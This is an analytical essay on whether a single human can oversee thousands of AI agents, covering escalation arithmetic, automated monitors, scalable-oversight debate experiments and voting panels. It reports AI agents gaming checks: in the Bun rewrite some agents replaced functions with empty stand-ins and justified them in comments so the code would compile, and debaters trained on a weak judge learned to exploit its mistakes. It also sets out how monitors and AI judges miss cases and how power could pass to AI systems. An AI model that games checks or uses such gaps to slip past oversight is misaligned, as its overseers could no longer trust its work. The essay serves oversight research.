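Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need them. States needed taxes, workers and motivated soldiers, which pushed them to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues count such investment among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. Even totalitarian states needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse particular orders, overthrow the government or let others overthrow it. Officials and judges also used discretion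 in applying the law.

Oil states are a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it depends on them less, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. It still needs that army, whereas AI could free a government from needing soldiers and officials as well.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace people with AI for ordinary reasons. A state that kept people in its defense forces and ministries might fall behind rivals that did not, and automated administration would eventually cost less. AI systems, if rulers could control them, would also not take bribes, build a following of their own or refuse orders on principle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if obedient AI performed the key functions of the state, dictators would no longer need supporters who could abandon or overthrow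 them.

If this is right, the arguments from workload, opinion and coalitions all fail, because each depends on the assumption that only people can do the work a ruler needs done. Every ruler in the historical record had human subordinates, so we have no historical evidence of what a ruler without them could do. But no state has yet automated its army or its civil service, and the reply is a forecast about technology that does not exist. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

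The reply also doesn't show that one person would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power may pass to the AI systems themselves, because people could not closely supervise work on such a scale.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime can jail a disloyal officer, but it cannot try or imprison an AI agent, which has no feelings that would make punishment matter to it. The paper concludes that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty. The same technology would also put many citizens out of work and leave them resentful.

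However, punishment would matter much less if developers could train AI systems to obey without it. The argument therefore depends on the paper's prediction that they cannot. A ruler might also find it hard to tell whether developers had succeeded. If the prediction is correct, rulers would have a reason to keep human officers, whom they can at least threaten with punishment.

Some people may stay indispensable after soldiers and officials have lost their leverage, because AI still needs chips, electricity, and the factories and power plants that supply them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models mathematically when people remain better off than they were before AI. In the model, a small elite that controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, stays better off until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not share the elite's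 aims. The rest of the population has no such protection because it lacks that control.

A ruler who had replaced other subordinates with machines would still depend on the people who run the chip plants and data centers. One person might own all of these facilities but could not operate them alone, and the operators could refuse orders until machines could do their jobs too. After that, the ruler would have no practical need to let anyone block a decision. Anyone who wanted a veto to survive would have to build it in beforehand, as in Forethought's proposal that several people approve orders to a large automated force.

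## Whether one person can rule on all the new cases

Aristotle reports the old complaint that a state has more business than one man can supervise, which is partly a complaint about time. AI systems can handle most of that business, but somebody still has to rule on novel cases. Whether one person can do it depends on how many such cases reach the top, how long each ruling takes, and how many later cases a ruling settles.

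### How a case reaches the top

In the flood example, a question would reach the mayor in roughly these steps:

1. The agent that schedules buses is about to take every bus off the hospital line. It searches the instructions and the file of earlier rulings for anything that allows or forbids this.
2. If a ruling fits, the agent follows it and the mayor never hears about the case.
3. If nothing fits, or two rulings conflict, the agent passes the question to an assistant, an AI system that collects questions from many agents. The assistant merges duplicates and settles whatever it can.
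4. The mayor gets the questions that remain, each with the relevant facts and options.
5. Her ruling goes into the file with a description of the cases it covers, and every agent can apply it from then on.

Lawyers use the word "precedent" for a ruling that later cases must follow. The more broadly the mayor writes one, the more time it saves. If she tells the agents to leave two buses on the hospital line tonight, she has settled one flood. If she tells them to keep enough buses running to bring in the night staff during any evacuation, she has also settled fires and chemical spills. But she will have ruled on spills without thinking about them, and if one happened next to the hospital, the buses should not bring the staff there.

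Precedents also affect how fast the number of new cases grows. Suppose it rises in proportion to A^β, where A is the number of agents. If β is 1, a hundred times as many agents raise a hundred times as many new cases, and one person eventually falls behind. If β is 0.5, they raise only ten times as many, because most agents run into situations that existing precedents already cover. The case for a single principal is much stronger if β is well below 1.

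### The arithmetic of attention

While the mayor is at work, she can keep up only if

questions per hour × minutes per ruling < 60.

The numbers in this example are invented. The mayor's AI systems now run the whole city, with 30,000 agents working day and night. Each agent meets one unprecedented question per 100 hours of work, which makes 300 an hour, or 7,200 a day. The mayor spends ten minutes on each ruling and works eight hours, so she can make 48 rulings a day. Her assistants must correctly settle the other 7,152, over 99.3% of the total. On average, each of her rulings has to settle 149 other questions. If the assistants get even 1% of their share wrong, they make about 72 wrong decisions a day, more than her 48 rulings.

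The result depends heavily on how often agents meet something new. At one question per 10,000 hours, only 72 would come up each day, and the mayor could answer them all herself by spending under seven minutes on each.

She also can't fill her whole day without making people wait. In the simplest model of a queue, questions arrive at random moments, rulings vary in length, and one person takes the questions in order. If ρ is the share of her time that rulings take up, the average wait before she starts on a question is

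wait = minutes per ruling × ρ / (1 − ρ).

With ten-minute rulings and room for 48 a day, the wait in working time grows like this:

| Questions per day | Share of the day filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 42 | 88% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 45 | 94% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 47 | 98% | 7 hours 50 minutes |

If every ruling took exactly ten minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still climb steeply as the mayor's workload neared the most she could handle. She can take urgent questions first, but the others then wait longer. To keep the average wait under half an hour, she has to take fewer than 36 questions a day, so the assistants have to settle more than 99.5% of all questions.

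The table also assumes that questions arrive only during office hours. If 48 came in evenly over 24 hours, 32 would arrive while she was away, and in the morning she would need more than five hours to clear them. A flood at night can't wait that long. Either somebody else rules at night, or the agents follow a standing order for cases nobody has ruled on, such as choosing the option the city can most easily reverse.

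### Lessons from operators of many robots

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem two decades ago, when they asked how many robots one operator could run. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described this number, called fan-out, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). A common formula for it is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The mayor's agents have a neglect time of 100 hours and an interaction time of ten minutes, so she could look after 601 of them if they worked only while she did. But they also work during the sixteen hours a day when she is away, so she can keep up with only about 200 of the 30,000.

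Operators do worse than this formula predicts. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added the time that simulated drones spent waiting for their operator. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation and were slow to notice when a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated setup where the operator handled only exceptions, which is closer to the mayor's job, the number fell by 36%. The same drop would leave her with about 31 rulings a day.

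Coding agents have had much shorter neglect times than the mayor's imaginary ones. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before its user's next turn. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If a user took 45 seconds to read and reply, the formula would give a fan-out of 2 for a typical run and 61 for a 45-minute one, though nobody could check 45 minutes of work in 45 seconds.

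OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a newer figure for actual use. In mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The figure reflects how much work researchers chose to have agents do, and they may have been able to supervise much more.

### One engineer and 64 agents

The best-documented case of one person directing a large job is in Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Sumner wrote its first version. In May 2026 he had Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. He used about 50 workflows, automated loops that hand out tasks to agents, and ran up to 64 agents at a time for 11 days. One agent wrote each piece of code.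 Two others, who saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong, looked for faults, and then an agent applied the fixes.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than Sumner could read. He read samples of their output and otherwise worked mostly through rules. Before translation began, he spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He counts only two big decisions in the project, whether to translate everything at once and how closely to copy the old design, and calls the rest "tactics".

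One of Sumner's rules shows how a precedent can reduce the number of cases a person must rule on. He had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, that is, to turn from source code into a runnable program without errors. Some agents did this by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify them. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours, and he didn't have to judge the stand-ins one by one.

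The new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms before Sumner merged it. He lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), all since fixed. He puts the cost of AI use at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released.

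Sumner works at Anthropic, whose model did the translation, and the count of regressions is his own. The job also suited a lone overseer unusually well. The old program determined almost everything the new one should do, and the agents could find their mistakes with more than a million automated checks, while a city has nothing like that. The port is good evidence that one expert can direct 64 agents when few cases are new, but weak evidence about work with many new cases.

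### When work grows faster than the people who check it

In a larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary work at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They analyzed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

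The company's volume of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became thinner. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of changes they commented on stayed at about three a month.

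The company still merged 85% of its changes, compared with 91% before, because AI did more of the reviewing and people spent less effort on the reviews they kept. The queue formula doesn't account for this way of coping. An overloaded mayor could also keep her queue short by approving most questions without reading them, and the formula would then seem to show that she could handle the load.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. The figures on review come from one company, and other changes there may have contributed to the trends.

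Other research on code review fits the same pattern. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output rose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. If rulings on AI work also take longer, the ten minutes in the mayor's example may be too few.

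OpenAI's figures suggest that agents on long tasks still need people often. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Even if only half needed help, once each, people would intervene about once per 12 hours' worth of human work, compared with one question per 100 hours in the invented example. But many interventions are probably ordinary corrections, and OpenAI does not report how many concerned something new. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome it could not determine.

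AI systems also seem to be answering questions that people used to answer. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Anthropic has published the largest monitoring figures of this kind. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two in every thousand records are flagged, so people see roughly one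 record in every one to two million.

One diligent person could handle fifty cases in a 40-hour week, at least if each takes less than 48 minutes. But the monitors look for signs of misbehavior, so they may miss new cases that involve none. The 50 are also the highest-priority cases, so the number may depend as much on how many cases people have time to review as on how many deserve review.

### Whether the assistants notice that a case is new

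The arithmetic so far depends on agents stopping when no ruling fits. An agent that wrongly thinks a ruling fits will not ask, so the case never reaches the mayor.

Most of the 19 regressions in Bun came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary line sat inside a check that runs only during testing, so Rust dropped it from the released version of the program. This broke a feature that updates web pages during development. The agents had treated a new case as a familiar one because it looked familiar, and the two AI reviewers who checked every line before it went in missed the mistake.

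Another regression came from a question that an agent had noticed and left open. The translated code contained a temporary number, with a comment that a later phase of the work should replace it. Nobody did, so the limit on how many file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit it. Leaving a comment in one of more than a thousand files did not escalate the question to Sumner, and he describes no step for bringing such comments to him.

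*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyzes mathematically how an agent might learn when to ask. At each step the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or check. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person checks. Overman and Bayati prove that if designers set the rewards and penalties correctly, any extra independence that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. This helps when an agent has an incentive not to ask. But the model assumes that the agent always knows what situation it is in, so the proof does not cover an agent that mistakes a new case for an old one.

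Current systems notice some of their own uncertainty. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to notes at jc-aiwiki on Anthropic's study of the product. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from that count how many questions it should have asked and didn't.

Telling agents to ask whenever they have the slightest doubt would catch more new cases but also raise many false alarms. Anthropic's monitor blocked only one decision in 47,000, but that still came to more than 21,000 blocks in August, or nearly 700 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person over 110 hours a day. For one person to answer every alarm, a detector for new cases would have to raise far fewer than that without missing the cases that matter.

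### Whether one person knows enough to rule

Sumner based his two big decisions on experience that few people have. He had built the first version of Bun partly by translating another program by hand, which taught him that translating everything at once works better than going piece by piece. The mayor has no such experience in most of the fields she rules on.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who have to answer without AI help. They think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect of the work, and ask only that somebody in the group can answer each question. A research project is much narrower than a city, so if one person can't be expected to understand a whole project, one mayor would find a similar standard even harder to meet. However, the audits test deep understanding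 of how something works, and many rulings need less.

Stopping an agent can require very little knowledge. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent whose original route across a grid ran through patches of lava. The simulated human didn't know where the agent was going and, when asked, picked at random from the moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent still reached its goal without touching the lava. A mayor who knows nothing about drainage could similarly order a pause whenever lives seem at risk. Deciding how many buses an evacuation can spare is harder, because either keeping or releasing buses puts somebody at risk.

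AI could brief her on each subject, but a briefing may leave her with less understanding than she thinks. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". This evidence is only indirect, because a mayor who takes advice is in a different position from programmers who let AI write their code. It does suggest that she should do some of the reasoning before reading the AI's answer. If two assistants give her opposite briefings, she also has to choose between them.

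### Dividing the subjects among several people

Suppose the mayor hands final decisions on transport, health, emergencies, buildings and water to five people, each working eight hours a day. Together they can make 240 rulings a day, which leaves the assistants to settle 96.7% of the 7,200 questions, compared with 99.3% when the mayor rules alone. The city would need 150 people to rule on every question. If a typical question touches three subjects and takes ten minutes from each of three specialists, the five can rule on only 80 a day. On the night of the flood, most of the questions would go to the person in charge of emergencies while the others had little to do. The company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers, but the work still grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

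Dividing the cases by subject brings more knowledge to each ruling. Someone who has run a hospital can tell when a general rule about night staff will fail, and so can write a precedent that safely covers many cases. But rulings on different subjects can conflict. The person for health may have ruled that night staff must always be able to get to work, and the person for emergencies that an evacuation may take any bus. In a flood, the two rulings conflict, so either somebody above both people has to decide or there has to be an agreed way of choosing between the rulings.

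Dividing the work among specialists doesn't by itself help with new cases that agents mistake for old ones, because agents don't refer those cases to anyone. The specialists could help if they also reviewed decisions that agents made without asking, because they would be more likely to notice a ruling applied where it didn't belong.

Dividing subjects among several people also does not create a team at the top. If five people each decide alone within a subject, each is the single principal for that subject. If the mayor can overrule them, she is still the only principal, and they are her advisers or deputies. She would depend on them only while AI briefings were a worse substitute for their knowledge.

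### Measuring how often one person is enough

A city or other large organization that already runs thousands of agents could collect most of the missing evidence from its own records. Staff could start by drawing a random sample of cases that agents settled without asking and giving them to a panel of specialists who do not know what the agents decided. The panel would judge whether an earlier ruling covered each case and, if not, what the right answer was.

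Finding rare mistakes this way takes a lot of work. If a fraction f of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation for their audits, where 90 checks give a 99% chance of catching a problem that affects 5% of the work. The same chance of catching a problem that affects 1% requires 459 checks. At ten minutes each, that is more than nine of the mayor's working days, so other people would have to do the checking even if she made every ruling herself.

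The organization could also estimate β by tracking new questions per thousand agent-hours as it added agents and rulings. The count would have to include the new cases that the panel found among those the agents hadn't asked about. Otherwise, β would look small if agents stopped asking.

Researchers could then test knowledge directly by giving the same new cases, with the same AI help, to individuals and to small groups of specialists. The cases would include past emergencies whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They would record how long each ruling took, how often it was wrong, and how often the resulting precedent gave a bad answer in a later case. Groups might make better rulings but take three times as many person-minutes, in which case the city would have to decide which cases are worth a group's time. A single mayor could probably handle this part of the job if individuals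 did as well as the groups, β was well below 1, and the panel found few missed cases. If the panel found many missed cases, the city would need better detection first, whoever made the rulings.

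## Whether disagreements between AI systems need one judge or several

A mayor who gets conflicting briefings from two AI systems has to choose between them, even if such cases are rare enough that she has time to handle them. In the bus example, one system might forecast that a new timetable will shorten the average journey by four minutes, and the other might forecast no gain because crowded buses will wait longer at every stop. The systems disagree about a fact, not about whose journeys matter most. The mayor could pick a forecast herself, ask several people to vote, or let the systems argue until they agree.

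### Why agreement between AI systems is not enough

Letting the AI systems argue out a disagreement takes no human time. This works well when they make different mistakes, because each can correct the other, but it fails when they make the same one. For example, if both learned about a city from a travel survey that left out night workers, they may agree on a timetable that strands those workers. The two AI reviewers of the Bun rewrite missed the same bugs.

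*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI judges, models that grade another AI system's output against written criteria. In one study, researchers tested eight judge designs on notes of medical visits. The judges were good at spotting added or altered facts, but they could barely tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A panel of such judges could therefore approve an incomplete note unanimously, so Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to check a random sample of the cases on which all the judges agreed, as well as the disputed ones.

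A human judge may know things that the AI systems don't, for example that a bridge on a new route closes most winters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people had probably supplied knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

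Adding a person can also make decisions worse. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and others' review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A human judge therefore helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong, which debate was meant to let people do.

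### Early debate experiments

Researchers first tested debate by giving the debaters an article, hiding it from the judge, and asking the judge which of two answers to a question about it was right. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) reported better results from longer exchanges, with people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. Debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

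A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, found that stronger language models could debate well enough to help judges answer the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without the article or any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The judges could learn what the article said only from the debaters, so these large gains may have come more from hearing the relevant passages than from weighing the arguments.

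Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried to separate these two effects. They ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each and AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. Compared with a judge who answered the question alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it gave a small advantage or none.

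Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only one consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Compared with that judge, a judge who heard a debate did slightly worse when the AI had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. In training, a judge who approves wrong answers teaches the AI to keep giving them.

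All these experiments used one judge for each question, so they could not show whether several judges would do better.

### What misleads a single judge

The mayor will usually have a view before she reads the arguments in a dispute. If one of the two forecasting systems has usually been right, she will probably favor it. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. They gave 192 people hard questions and access to a GPT-4 model that was right on 75% of them, and told them it was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

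In a second study by the same researchers, participants read long answers from the model and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A mayor who looks into a forecast by herself may likewise become more confident without being better informed. She can ask an AI system, rather than a colleague, for the opposing argument, though the 2025 results suggest this helps mainly when the favored system is wrong.

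Debate may be more useful for training AI than for advising people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticize it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Developers can use such verdicts as training rewards, so their accuracy matters. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, which has no critic. In the other two, it made no difference. The score averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

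Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of merely repeating them. The evidence comes from only five combinations, so this is a plausible hypothesis and not an established rule. When they removed the rebuttals, a single independent critique still brought most of the benefit. This is encouraging for a lone overseer with little time, although the study had no human participants.

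Training with debate can also teach debaters to win without being right. In a 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues rewarded debaters based on a weaker AI judge's verdicts. The system's accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The gap in ability between the judge and the AI matters as well. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had AI systems play four oversight games, one of them a debate, and rated their ability with Elo scores. When the overseen system led its overseer by 400 points, enough for a chess player to expect about ten wins for every loss, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. The rates fell further as the gap widened. If the best method leaves a judge right only about half the time, more judges of the same kind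 will add very little.

### When a majority beats one judge

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns questions with two possible answers. It assumes that each judge is right with the same probability, p, and that one judge's mistakes do not make another's more likely. With an odd number of judges, n, the chance that the majority is right is

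P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

Suppose five judges decide by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are right is 20%, that exactly four are is 41%, and that all five are is 33%. The majority is therefore right 94% of the time, so the panel makes about 6 mistakes in 100 cases where one judge would make 20.

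By the same formula, when judges are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. Even competent people could be right less than half the time if an AI system presented a false forecast skillfully enough.

Judges also share sources of error. Suppose that in 30% of cases something makes all five give the same verdict, such as a misleading chart that they have all seen. In those cases the panel is only as good as one judge, which gives

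0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 94% ≈ 90%.

Three fully independent judges would do as well. Enlarging the panel whose judges share 30% of their verdicts could not raise its accuracy above 94%, because the panel would still be wrong in a fifth of the shared cases. Adding two judges with different backgrounds can therefore improve accuracy more than adding ten with the same background.

A panel of five judges can take less than five times as long as a single judge if they vote one after another and stop when three agree. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the panel needs about 3.6 votes per case on average. This is still a lot for a city that already struggles to find time for its rulings.

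The theorem describes how to combine opinions and doesn't require anybody to share power. The mayor could ask four colleagues for written verdicts, add her own, and follow the majority, while keeping the legal right to decide alone. However, she benefits only if she follows the majority when it disagrees with her. If she always overrules it, she is right 80% of the time, as she would be alone. A rule binding her to the vote would stop her from overruling it, but would also turn her advisers into a team at the top.

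### Voting, discussion and forced agreement

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports tests of several kinds of panel. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true statement in each pair, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn.

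The 507 human participants were not experts. Each chose a statement, said how confident they were, read an exchange, and chose again. The researchers included roughly equal numbers of people who began with a true belief about the general subject and people who began with a false one, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let them measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

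Among 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. About 21% of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% moved the other way. In the consultancy, 80 people questioned one AI that argued for one answer. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

To test voting by groups of judges, the researchers then sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, without bringing them together. They counted their answers first equally and then with more weight for confident judges. In a separate test, two to four people talked in an online room for three to ten minutes after the debate, and then each gave a final answer without having to agree. Other participants each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The researchers required consensus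 only from AI judges, in parallel experiments with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Three people, equal votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Two to four people, free discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
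| One person talking with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| One AI judge | 52.3% | 50.8% | |
| Three AI judges, equal votes | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Three AI judges, votes weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three AI judges, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three AI judges, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

*Percentages for the two human discussion groups and for the AI free discussion count each judge's own answer. The other group rows count the panel's answer.*

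After the debate, human panels with equal votes were right 4.9 points more often than people who judged alone, and panels that weighted votes by confidence were right 7.7 points more often. Both kinds of panel improved significantly from where they started, but so did the single judges, and the panels started slightly higher.

A closer comparison uses everyone in the three experiments from which the researchers drew the panels. Of those 324 people, 190 (58.6%) gave the right answer after the debate. For three independent judges of that accuracy, Condorcet's formula predicts a majority that is right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the panels achieved. But with only 72 panels, chance alone could move the result by about 11 points in either direction, so it is also consistent with panels being no more accurate than single judges.

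The panels' accuracy also depended on what their members believed at the start. When most members began with a true belief about the subject, the panel was right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for single judges who began with a true belief. When most members began with a false belief, the panel was right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for single judges. Voting helped only the first group of panels, as one would expect when judges in the second group were wrong more often than right.

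Free discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people were 63.0% accurate after reading the debate and 62.2% accurate after discussing it. They finished 4.6 points above the single judges, but they had started almost 11 points above them. Discussion did raise their average confidence from 66 to 71, so a board that deliberates could feel surer of its decision without having improved it.

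### What forced agreement did to AI judges

The AI judges knew most of the answers before the debate, so the researchers instructed each of them to hold a true or a false belief about the subject. Each panel of three had two judges with one belief and one with the other. Requiring the judges to agree gave the worst result of the four arrangements, 6.7 points below a single AI judge. The loss was concentrated in panels where most judges held the true belief, and their accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

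Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5% of majority judges. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%. Minority judges who held the right answer gave it up more often than those who held the wrong answer corrected it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

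Deadlock could account for much of the 4.9-point drop during discussion, because about 4% of the panels never reached agreement and the researchers counted all of them as wrong. A city board that had to reach agreement would face a similar problem, because it would still have to run the buses when its members couldn't agree.

Larger panels did not help either. Seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than three under any arrangement.

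The experiment used only short factual questions. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them, and they call their findings on panels preliminary. A forecast of bus ridership involves more reasoning and has no answer to look up.

### Groups and individuals in other fields

The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested committees on a task closer to running a city. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), they had Princeton students act as central bankers in a simulated economy, first alone and then in groups of five. Demand shifted at an unannounced moment, and the students had to spot the change in noisy data and adjust the interest rate. Groups made better decisions on average and did not need significantly more data than individuals before acting. Requiring unanimity did not significantly slow them down. In a later experiment by Blinder and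 Morgan, groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

The mayor's decisions resemble this work in one useful way, because she also has to notice when a rule has stopped working. But the students all saw the same figures, and they lost only points in a game when they made mistakes.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes a two-year tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events around the world. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams whose members shared information and explained their reasoning. The teams were more accurate. The organizers also put the best 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams, which improved results further. A city that kept a record of who had been right about past disputes could pick its panel the same way.

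In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquín Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

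These results seem to contradict the 2026 finding that discussion adds nothing, possibly because the tasks differed in how much people had to share. One person may know the height of a nearby building and another the number of floors in the tower, and together they can correct a wild guess. People who have just read the same short debate and have to choose between two statements have much less to exchange. The forecasting teams also had months to learn to work together, while the 2026 participants were strangers with a few minutes to talk.

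If this explanation is right, a panel would help the mayor most when its members know different things, such as how drivers swap shifts and how many passengers a crowded stop can handle. If they have read only the two AI systems' arguments, she should collect their votes before they discuss the case.

### Whether AI judges can fill the other seats

A defender of a single principal can reply that the mayor doesn't need human colleagues for any of this, because she could run five AI judges, which cost little, don't get tired, and cannot delay her decisions.

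In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested a close version of the idea with three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered a question alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed. The tasks were estimating how many disks a jar held, judging papers submitted to an AI conference, spotting sabotage by an AI agent, and forecasting matches at the 2026 World Cup.

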